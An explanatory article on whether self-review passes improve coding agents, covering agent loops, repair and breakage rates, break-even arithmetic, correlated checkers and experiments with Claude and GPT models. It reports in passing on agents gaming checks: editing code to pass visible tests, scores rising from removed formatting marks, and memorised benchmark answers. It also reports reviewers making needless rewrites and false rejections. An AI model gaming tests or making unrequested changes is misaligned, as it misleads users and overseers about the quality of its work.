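# Do self-review passes make coding agents more reliable?

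## What a self-review pass is

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that reads a project's files, changes them, runs commands and reports the results. A self-review pass is an extra step at the end of that work, in which the same model inspects what it has just produced and may revise it. Developers can ask for the step in an instruction, build it into the software around the model, or train the model to do it without being asked. The aim is to catch mistakes before a person sees them. Researchers have tested in several different ways whether the pass catches enough mistakes to justify the extra step and outweigh the mistakes it introduces.

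### One run of a coding agent

A language model on its own only produces text. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system that pursues software objectives through actions in a development environment. These actions go through ordinary software called the harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the harness as everything that turns a model into an agent, including its instructions, tools, stored memory and rules for when to stop. By that definition, a model called once without a harness is not an agent.

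*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the prompt, the text the model receives, from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

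The run ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool request. In Codex, a closing message such as "I added the file you asked for" returns control to the user, and the loop does not check whether the message is true. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a similar rule for an ordinary Claude Code session, which stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. A self-review pass is one way to check the model's claim that its work is done.

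The draft is the complete piece of work that exists when the review begins. Most agents also check things as they go, but an agent that runs the tests, gets an error and edits a line is still drafting. A course page from Anthropic likewise distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through the whole task from a final check that comes after it. The boundary can be hard to find in a long recording of an agent at work, so experimenters set the starting point of the review themselves. For example, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, start the review only after the agent has submitted its patch, the finished set of changes to the files.

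### One pass on a small bug

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) traces a bug simple enough to follow by hand. The task is a Python function that encrypts a string by moving each letter 4 places along the alphabet, so "hi" should become "lm". The faulty program moves each letter 12 places and returns "tu".

Suppose an agent has written the version that shifts by 12 and declared it finished. The pass begins when the harness sends the model the task and the code with an instruction to look for mistakes. In the inspection, the model compares the code with the task. It may reason through what the code does to "hi" or, if it has the tools, run the function and look at the output. The verdict should be that the code is wrong because it shifts by 12 when the task specifies 4. The revision changes the 12 to 4. The pass then stops, either because the harness allows only one round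 or because another look finds no mistakes.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The model can overlook the 12, or spot a problem and change the wrong line. It can also break a correct program. Gao and colleagues gave the model the correct version of this function with an error report left over from the old version, presented as if it described the current code, and the model put the 12 back.

A review pass that makes a wrong draft correct has produced a fix, and the reverse change is called a regression. Any other draft stays correct or stays wrong, even if the review changes much of its code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from programming-contest problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers. In one case, GPT-5.5 reviewed its own failing draft and restored deleted values in a data structure while keeping the rest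 of the design, and the program passed. In another, it removed a small check that handled an unusual input, and a passing program failed.

### How the passes differ

Researchers use the word "review" for rather different procedures, and a result for one need not carry over to another.

Probably the most important difference is whether the reviewer can run the code. In a reading-only review it cannot. Xiang and colleagues, for example, tell their reviewer to reason "purely from code inspection". Other set-ups supply execution feedback, meaning test outcomes, error messages and other output from running the program. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive an improvement loop, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated improvement tends to follow that ranking. However, running code is only as informative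 as the tests. A model that misread the cipher task could write a test that expects "tu", and the wrong program would pass it. Mohsin and colleagues warn about this kind of misreading, shared by the test and the program. One of their procedures runs each test on the project with and without the patch, and gives no credit to a test that passes both times. This excludes tests that check nothing, but it would not exclude a test expecting "tu".

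Reviews also differ in whether the reviewer has access to the conversation that produced the draft. In a same-session review, that conversation is still in the prompt, so the model reads its old reasoning along with its code. A fresh-context review uses the same model in a new session without that conversation. Claude Code can do this with a subagent, a helper that normally starts with an empty conversation; a variant called a fork starts with a copy of the existing one. Anthropic recommends the fresh start for final checks so that the verdict is "not colored by the assumptions that produced the code". However, the new session also lacks what the model learned about the project while writing the code, so the reviewer has to look it up again or do without it.

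Only a review by the same model is strictly self-review, but many experiments also include cross-model review, where a different model inspects the draft. Comparing the two helps show whether a bad result comes from the difficulty of reviewing in general or from a model being a poor judge of its own work. Xiang and colleagues ran all four pairings of writer and reviewer with their two models. Gao and colleagues collected five verdicts on every revision: the writer's own declaration, a fresh session of the same model, a larger model from the same family, a model from another family, and the result of running tests.

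The reviewer's options after reaching a verdict also matter. Xiang and colleagues require it to return a whole program, either the original or a changed one. The reviewer therefore makes no separate decision about whether to intervene, and they suspect that this encouraged needless rewriting. Their instruction asks for "inefficiencies" as well as bugs, so the reviewer may find something to change even in a correct program. An unrequested change is an edit that neither the task nor a real defect called for. A reviewer that may only comment, or only accept and reject, cannot break anything directly. It can still issue a false rejection, a verdict that correct code is faulty, and whoever acts on that verdict may then break the code. Gao and colleagues propose limiting the model to three explicit replies: keep the code, supply a patch, or hand the matter on with a reason.

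Finally, the number of rounds varies. Xiang and colleagues allow one, and Mohsin and colleagues allow up to three. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues forced every run through three revisions to see how continued revision affects code that is already correct. For visual work, where the agent compares a screenshot with a design, Anthropic tells engineers that two or three rounds are normal. Each further round can fix errors but can also introduce them into a correct program.

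### Where the idea came from

Chen and colleagues trace the loop of producing, criticising and revising to two papers from 2023, which date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and revised it using that feedback. It repeated this until the feedback signalled a stop, for at most four rounds. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, received a signal of success or failure, wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and carried that note into the next attempt. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own. Shinn and colleagues already saw that bad tests can mislead in both directions, since a wrong program can pass and end the work early, while a correct program can fail and lead to an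 unnecessary repair. They preferred the second error because the model might recognise the faulty test and leave the code alone. According to Chen and colleagues, newer systems nearly always tie the criticism to an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

In Zhou and colleagues' terms, a loop like *Self-Refine* changes only the current work and not the agent. The same is true of an ordinary self-review pass, so catching the 12 in one program does not by itself prevent a similar mistake in the next.

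### How researchers score correctness

Counting fixes and regressions requires knowing which programs are correct. Researchers usually determine this with hidden tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the outputs against the expected ones. The tests are hidden from both the writer and the reviewer, because a reviewer who could see them could edit the code until it passed. Researchers run the tests on the draft and again on the reviewed version, then compare the results.

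Four collections of tasks, or benchmarks, come up repeatedly:

- HumanEval contains 164 tasks, each asking for a Python function that matches a written description, and Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, are among its recent users.
- LiveCodeBench gathers recent problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so that Xiang and colleagues, for instance, could choose problems published after their models' training data ended.
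- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented in 2024, consists of 500 human-checked tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects.
- TerminalBench tests how well models work in real command-line environments, as Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, describes it.

SWE-bench Verified comes closest to everyday maintenance work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model receives the project and a description of the problem, and must find and change the relevant code itself. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a patch succeeds if it passes the tests that expose the reported problem and keeps the project's existing tests passing. The second requirement matters for reviews because it catches some of the damage that excessive revision does elsewhere in the project.

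Zhou and colleagues point out that passing a test confirms only selected behaviour. A reviewer who repairs a real fault that no test covers therefore doesn't raise the score, and one who rearranges working code usually doesn't lower it. The score can also rise without any improvement in the code's logic. One fix that Xiang and colleagues inspected removed the surrounding formatting marks that had kept the scoring software from reading a program.

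The age of the tasks is also a problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A model that remembers the answers writes more drafts that are already correct, so a review pass has fewer errors to fix and more chances to break working code. Real improvement in models has the same effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. Two review experiments run less than a year apart may therefore start from very different drafts.

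### Better or busier

A self-review pass makes an agent better if it produces more fixes than regressions and takes an acceptable amount of time and compute. Extra reading, testing and rewriting are not improvements in themselves.

If 70 of 100 drafts are correct, and a review of all 100 fixes 6 of the wrong ones but breaks 6 of the correct ones, the score stays at 70. If the review breaks only 2, the score rises to 74. The net change depends on both how many drafts were correct at the start and how good the review is. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this relation.

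A self-review pass takes time and money even when it changes nothing. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiment, 78 to 85% of the review passes left the code as it was, which is the right outcome only if the draft was already correct. On Xiang and colleagues' single-file programs, having a model review its own draft added 12 to 16 cents and 29 to 50 seconds per task. That expense is trivial compared with the cost of a serious bug in a payment system, but it matters more for an agent that makes thousands of small changes a day. The same money could also pay for a second, independent attempt at the task.

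## When a second pass should help, in theory

Gao and colleagues calculate the net effect of a review pass from three quantities. Let q be the share of drafts that are right before the review. The repair rate, α, is the share of wrong drafts that the review turns into right ones. The breakage rate, β, is the share of right drafts that it turns into wrong ones. Wrong drafts make up 1 − q of the total, so fixes come to (1 − q)α and regressions to qβ, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them:

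change in accuracy = (1 − q)α − qβ

Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy, α/(α + β). A pass raises accuracy when q is below that figure and lowers it when q is above.

A hypothetical reviewer fixes 30% of wrong drafts (α = 0.30) and breaks 5% of correct ones (β = 0.05). If an agent gets 70 of 100 drafts right, the review fixes an average of 9 wrong drafts and breaks 3.5 correct ones, a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the agent gets 95 right, the same review fixes an average of 1.5 and breaks 4.75, a net loss of 3.25 points. The review breaks even when the agent gets 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%, of its drafts right.

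A second pass helps when α/β is larger than q/(1 − q), the number of right drafts for every wrong one. That number is 2.3 for an agent that is right 70% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, so a reviewer has to break correct code far less often as the agent improves. Because only the ratio of the two rates determines whether the pass helps, a reviewer that makes half as many fixes and half as many regressions has the same break-even point, with smaller gains and losses.

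*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) arrives at the same rule for finance questions, counting the separate facts in an answer instead of whole answers. Repair is worthwhile only if the share of missing or wrong facts is at least d/(f + d), where f is the share of missed facts that the repair recovers and d is the share of correct facts that it loses. The agreement is expected because the formula is simple arithmetic that holds exactly for any batch of drafts with known outcomes. Using it to predict results for new drafts requires assuming that α and β will stay the same. They may not for a stronger agent, whose remaining errors are probably harder to find. Its true α could be well below 0.30, and the loss at 95% correspondingly larger.

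### Repeated passes

Running the review again applies the same sum to the new accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, work out where this leads if the rates never change. Writing L for the break-even accuracy, accuracy after n passes is:

L + (1 − α − β)ⁿ × (q − L)

Each pass multiplies the distance from break-even by the same factor, which is 0.65 for the invented reviewer.

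| Passes | Agent that starts at 70% | Agent that starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 85.8% |

Both agents end up at about 85.7%. The score then stays level because each further pass fixes about 4.3 drafts in 100 and breaks about 4.3 others.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same curve and tested it on eight models and eight sets of tasks, including HumanEval. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, and when they set different starting accuracies, the final accuracy was the same. However, the models were from the GPT-4 Turbo generation or earlier, or of similar strength, and each round only repeated the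 question, without outside feedback. The derivation also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round, whereas a coding agent that reviews in the same session still has its earlier attempts in the prompt.

A more general reason to doubt constant rates is that the easy repairs happen first. Suppose half the wrong drafts contain slips that the reviewer repairs 60% of the time, and the other half contain faults it never repairs. On the first pass, α is 0.30. Ignoring regressions, it drops to 0.17 on the second pass and 0.08 on the third, even though the reviewer is as capable as before. With β still at 0.05, the fall to 0.17 lowers break-even from 85.7% to about 77%. An agent that rose from 70% to 75.5% on the first pass therefore has almost nothing to gain from a second.

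*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that coding models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, needed at most two passes to solve most of the problems they could recover from. After that, they kept returning to the same places in the code and making similar edits. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) reports a similar pattern for proofs in Lean 4, a language whose compiler checks each step. One repair attempt achieved most of the available gain because repair worked mainly on shallow, local failures.

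The breakage rate, β, can also change. Fragile programs tend to break early, which lowers β on later passes, while a misleading error report raises it. Gao and colleagues therefore define both rates for a given kind of evidence rather than as fixed traits of a model.

### Right at some point, and right at the end

An agent can write a correct version during a run and still hand over a wrong one. Further passes cannot lower the share of runs that were right at least once, because those runs still count if a later edit breaks the code. The share right at the end can fall, since each pass may break correct drafts as well as fix wrong ones. With the invented rates, the agent that starts at 95% has been right at least once in 96.5% of runs after one pass and 98.3% after three, while the share right at the end falls to 91.8% and then 88.3%.

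Gao and colleagues forced a small model through three revisions with up-to-date error reports. The share of runs that had been correct at any point rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and 85.3%, but the share currently correct fell from 82.0% to 67.3% and 69.3%.

The damage is smaller when the agent decides when to stop. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved coding agents' patches after every step on SWE-bench tasks and later tested each version. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 1% to 8% ended with an incorrect one, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures cover everything the agents did after the first correct patch, including ordinary drafting, so they do not show how often a separate review pass would break a correct patch.

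Stopping at the first correct version would avoid these losses, but the agent cannot access the hidden tests that identify it. The harness could save earlier versions, though it would still need a reliable way to choose among them at the end. For the same reason, an experiment that counts a task as solved if any version passed does not show whether review improves the version the user receives.

### Finding a fault and correcting it

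The repair rate combines two abilities. The reviewer has to flag the wrong draft, and the revision has to make it right. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits both rates in this way:

α = detection rate × correction rate

β = false-alarm rate × damage rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer flags, and the correction rate is the share of those that the revision fixes. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer flags, and the damage rate is the share of those that the revision breaks. The invented α of 0.30 could come from detecting half the wrong drafts and correcting 60% of those detected. The β of 0.05 could come from flagging 20% of the correct drafts and breaking a quarter of those flagged. This split assumes that revision happens only after a flag. If the reviewer has to return a whole program, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment,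 it can change code it never judged wrong.

Suppose 95 of every 100 drafts are right, and a reviewer flags half of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones. On average, it flags 2.5 wrong drafts and 19 right ones, so 88% of its objections are mistaken. Telling the reviewer to be stricter may help it catch more wrong drafts, but it will usually also flag more of the right ones, which are 19 times as common.

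A second pass has to detect an error and then correct it, and either step can limit the results. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a system supplied the correct reference value whenever it flagged a claim. Correction then succeeded 80 to 97% of the time, while detection ranged from 19 to 94%, so detection determined most of the difference in results. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a retry that included a diagnosis recovered 18.5% of failed chains of mathematical reasoning, against 15.1% for a plain retry. At most about 16% of the failures contained a correct beginning that a repair could keep, so for the rest the model had to solve the problem again. Both problems can occur in code. One wrong number in a cipher is easy to correct once the reviewer has found it, but a patch based on a misreading of the bug report may need a complete rewrite.

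A reviewer can also achieve a high detection rate by rejecting nearly everything. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review caught a larger share of errors than any other arrangement but did not significantly improve accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers. The revising model kept its answer after 15 of these 18 false rejections, and the 3 answers it changed all became wrong. The breakage rate was only about 0.06, mostly because the model did not act on most of the false rejections. If it had acted on every rejection, accuracy would have fallen below the level without review.

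### Why checking can be easier than writing

The main theoretical argument for self-review is that a model may be able to recognise a mistake it could not avoid making. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that producing a solution means searching through a very large number of possibilities, while checking means examining one candidate. Whether that search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question. Human memory shows a similar difference, since people often recognise a name they could not recall.

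*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this for difficult mathematics. Three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had originally got right. A model that approved every step would only match its original share, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Whether the solutions would then improve depends on how the models correct the steps they reject.

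Checking is not always easier than producing an answer, though. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a producer needs only one acceptable answer, while a checker may have to separate borderline right answers from borderline wrong ones. The same is true of much programming. The writer can choose a plain design that is easy to get right, but the reviewer has to decide whether the design it receives works on every input. Confirming that a particular bug exists is much easier, because one failing input proves it. The argument that checking is easier is therefore strongest for a reviewer that can run the code and has to produce a failing input before it changes anything.

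### Why a reviewer can miss what the writer missed

The argument against self-review is that the missing knowledge that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel by swapping the required minutes for jet and piston aircraft. Claude reviewed the function five times without being given the rule and called the swapped values correct every time. OpenAI's Codex also missed the bug in all five runs, while Google's Gemini caught it in all five. Every reviewer missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes.

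Claude caught all of Zietsman's textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends one step early. Each experiment used only five planted bugs, so the results cannot show how common shared blind spots are in real work, but they suggest that self-review should be better at catching slips than mistaken beliefs about the task.

Besides lacking knowledge, a reviewer can be misled by reading a faulty draft. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% when they saw the repaired code. The share of tests that treated the faulty behaviour as correct was 3.84% with the buggy code and 0.46% with the repaired code. Reviewers don't have the repaired code to work from, but 4.50% of tests exposed the bug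 when the models first described what the method was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that they did not use when they could see the faulty code.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often when it appeared in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap. But many of the planted errors were very simple, such as a wrong sum. When Tsui presented models' own unplanted errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. A fresh-context review may catch errors that the model has the knowledge to correct, but it cannot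 supply a fuel rule that the model never learned.

### Why two checks do not simply multiply

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of wrong drafts and another accepts 5%. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that only 0.5% of wrong drafts will get past both. That is valid only if the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the shares of wrong drafts that each checker accepts, Gao and colleagues give the share that both accept as:

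f₁f₂ + D

D is the shared error, the amount by which joint acceptance exceeds the product. It is zero if a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. With rates of 10% and 5%, joint acceptance can be as high as 5%, which happens when the weaker checker misses everything that the better one misses. They also express D through the correlation ρ between the two checkers' errors:

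D = ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 makes D about 2% here. The two checkers together then accept about 2.5% of wrong drafts, five times the figure from multiplying their individual rates.

When a coding agent declares a draft finished, it has in effect checked it once, so a self-review pass sees only the errors that the first check missed. Suppose the writer accepts 10% of all wrong drafts, the reviewer would accept 5%, and both would accept 2.5%. The reviewer then misses a quarter of the wrong drafts that reach it, although it would miss only 5% of wrong drafts in general. A model may therefore be less useful on its own drafts than its record at finding other people's bugs suggests.

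Adding more checks of the same kind has the same problem. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates an example in which half the answers start out right and each check accepts 30% of the wrong answers and all of the right ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right, but with a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, 95.3% would be. The wrong answers that pass one check are the ones most likely to pass the next, and if some pass every time, repeating the check won't remove them.

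Using a different model as the reviewer may reduce D without reducing joint misses by much. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Joint misses also depend on the product f₁f₂, so a reviewer with different blind spots can still be a poor choice if it misses more errors overall. The study used factual claims, and the size of the effect may differ for code.

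Checkers can also share an error because they rely on the same material. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs for computing satellite statistics, written in different languages, that agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong because both programs used the same table of constants, which was based on a misreading of the source catalogue. An agent that misreads the cipher task and then writes a test expecting "tu" makes the same kind of mistake. An example from the user with its expected output would be a better check because it does not depend on the agent's reading of the request.

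## Experiments in which the reviewer can only read the code

The debate over whether models can review their own work began with school mathematics and general-knowledge questions and later moved to code. The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they exposed design flaws that can still make self-review look more effective than it is.

### The finding that started the dispute

By 2023, several groups had reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of this work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds.

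In some earlier experiments, the model tried again only if the answer key showed that its answer was wrong. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on the math problems and 41.8% on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the math problems.

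If review stops once an answer matches the answer key, the model cannot change a correct answer, so the breakage rate, β, is zero. For code, the hidden tests would serve as the answer key.

Huang and colleagues also objected to two comparisons. In a constrained writing task from *Self-Refine*, the instructions for revising described the requirements more fully than the instructions for the first draft, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. The other comparison did not account for the number of responses generated. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Majority voting is harder with programs than with numerical answers,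 but comparing methods at an equal number of responses matters for code as well.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error detection and correction separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, which helps explain why unaided review failed. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The best model, GPT-4, found the exact step or correctly reported no mistake in only 52.87% of cases, although human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost completely. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its corrections improved the results on all five kinds of puzzle and did little damage to answers that were already right.

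When Tyen and colleagues asked models for a written check of every step instead of one verdict on the whole solution, the models reported mistakes in more of the flawless solutions, probably because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. One model had written all the solutions, so these results mostly concern finding mistakes in another model's work.

In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which a prompted model had successfully corrected itself using its own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction (reported in Song 2026, *Cross-Context Review*).

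### What newer models have changed

That verdict no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models without any outside feedback. Pooled across the models, revision improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a formula, where a model can check its answer clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than about 2% of them.

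On harder reasoning questions, the gains were smaller and less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of the answers in one multiple-choice set and broke 13.25%. Gemini 3 Pro changed far fewer answers. On a set of open-ended questions, it started at 80.9% accuracy, fixed 1.8% of all answers and broke 0.4%, giving an α of about 9%, a β of about 0.5% and a break-even accuracy of about 95%. It fixed few of its wrong answers, but review still raised its accuracy because it broke even fewer correct ones. Stav and colleagues did not test code or compare revision with other uses of the same computing budget.

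Results from open-weight models are less favourable. Zhang (2026) tested 29 of them in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Two models' results on BoolQ illustrate the break-even rule. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3%, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. It started above its break-even accuracy of about 86.5% and lost accuracy, with 122 fixes and 159 regressions. Olmo-3.1-32B started at 85.8%, repaired 20.7% of its wrong answers and broke 1.4% of its right ones. It started below its break-even accuracy of about 93.6% and gained 1.7 points.

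The wording of the instruction affects these rates. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded requests to revise the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral request lowered it least, while wording that pressed the model to change its answer added more regressions than fixes. Telling an agent to "find the bugs" in finished code may apply similar pressure, but Zhang did not test that.

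### Claude and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers

The most direct test on code is the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The four review conditions and two solo baselines make six conditions in total. The reviewer received only the problem and the draft, so even the self-reviews took place in a fresh context.

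GPT-5.5 on its own got 83 problems right and 33 wrong, while Opus got 106 right and 10 wrong. Those totals and the counts of fixes and regressions give the repair and breakage rates below. The last column divides the extra cost of reviewing all 116 drafts by the net gain in correct solutions.

| Writer | Reviewer | Before | After | Fixes | Regressions | α | β | Break-even | Extra cost per net fix |
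|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | 64% | 7.2% | 89.8% | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | 79% | 6.0% | 92.9% | $1.40 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 30% | 2.8% | 91.4% | No net fixes |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | 30% | 12.3% | 71.0% | Net loss |

Reviewing its own drafts raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.9 points. Solving the problems from scratch a second time would on average have produced the same 71.6% score, so the gain did not come simply from having another try. The gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

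GPT-5.5 did harm when it reviewed Opus's drafts, causing a net loss of ten problems. Little of that loss came from Opus having fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct ones to break. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken drafts at the same rates as when it reviewed its own, it would have fixed about 6.4 and broken about 7.7, a net loss of roughly one problem. But it fixed less than half as large a share of Opus's wrong drafts as of its own, and broke a much larger share of the correct ones.

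The fall in α is easy to believe, since a stronger writer probably leaves harder errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Li that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. The rise in β is harder to explain. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 had few real errors to find, so it tended to rewrite instead.

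They inspected a few cases by hand. In one regression, Opus had solved a moving-median problem with a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with heaps, and the new program failed. In another, Opus reviewed its own passing program and changed how it counted optional digits at a boundary. GPT-5.5 broke one of its own programs by deleting the small check described earlier.

From these cases, Xiang and colleagues propose that helpful reviewers make small repairs and harmful ones rewrite. Their examples don't all fit this pattern, since the harmful deletion of a check was a small edit, and one of GPT-5.5's three successful repairs of Opus drafts replaced the whole method. They did not count rewrites across the full sample, so their explanation for the high β is a reasonable guess. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) concerns a related fault, overcorrection by models that judge whether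 code meets its requirements.

#### What the review costs

For a developer free to choose which model writes the code, switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus was much better value than either review. Without any review, the switch would have cost an extra $4.18 over the whole set and solved 23 more problems, or about 18 cents for each additional one, compared with 94 cents for GPT-5.5's self-review. Opus working alone solved 106 problems at 22.6 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with self-review solved 98 at 31.2 cents.

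Review was easier to justify when the writer had to be GPT-5.5. Review by Opus then led to a higher score than self-review, but added 74 seconds per problem compared with 29. Self-review of Opus drafts cost about $19 in total and did not change the score.

Xiang and colleagues think Opus had probably already done most of the useful checking while writing. It took 86 seconds per problem on its own, compared with 38.5 for GPT-5.5. If they are right, GPT-5.5's self-review partly made up for a quicker first draft, and letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer at the start might have achieved some of the same gain. The experiment ran both models only at the "high" reasoning setting, so it cannot separate the value of reviewing from the value of extra reasoning.

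#### How far the numbers can be trusted

The repair rates for Opus drafts are based on only ten wrong programs. Three repairs out of ten give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. Opus reviewing its own drafts could therefore help or hurt modestly, despite the apparent tie. The evidence that GPT-5.5 harmed the Opus drafts is stronger, but it is barely significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.046).

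One of Opus's repairs to GPT-5.5's drafts only removed formatting marks. If others did the same, the 79% repair rate overstates how well Opus corrected faulty code.

The tasks are self-contained contest problems with full written specifications, whereas a reviewer of a patch in a large project has to understand code it cannot see and may break something in another file. The prompt also matters because it gave the reviewer no separate option to leave the program alone. In an extreme example of such an option's effect, Zhang found that one small model on GSM8K produced no fixes and no regressions when told to reply KEEP or CHANGE under a rule that kept the answer by default. A more cautious prompt might therefore have protected the Opus drafts, but it could also have prevented some of the 21 repairs that GPT-5.5 made to its own drafts.

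### Reviewing in the same session or a fresh one

When a coding agent reviews its own code, the prompt usually still contains the conversation in which it wrote that code. That conversation includes the agent's reasoning and any mistakes in it, so a review in a fresh session might be more independent.

Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work: ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The model reviewed them in four ways:

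- once in the session that had produced the work;
- twice in that session, with the first review visible;
- in a fresh session that also contained the original request;
- in a fresh session that contained only the finished work.

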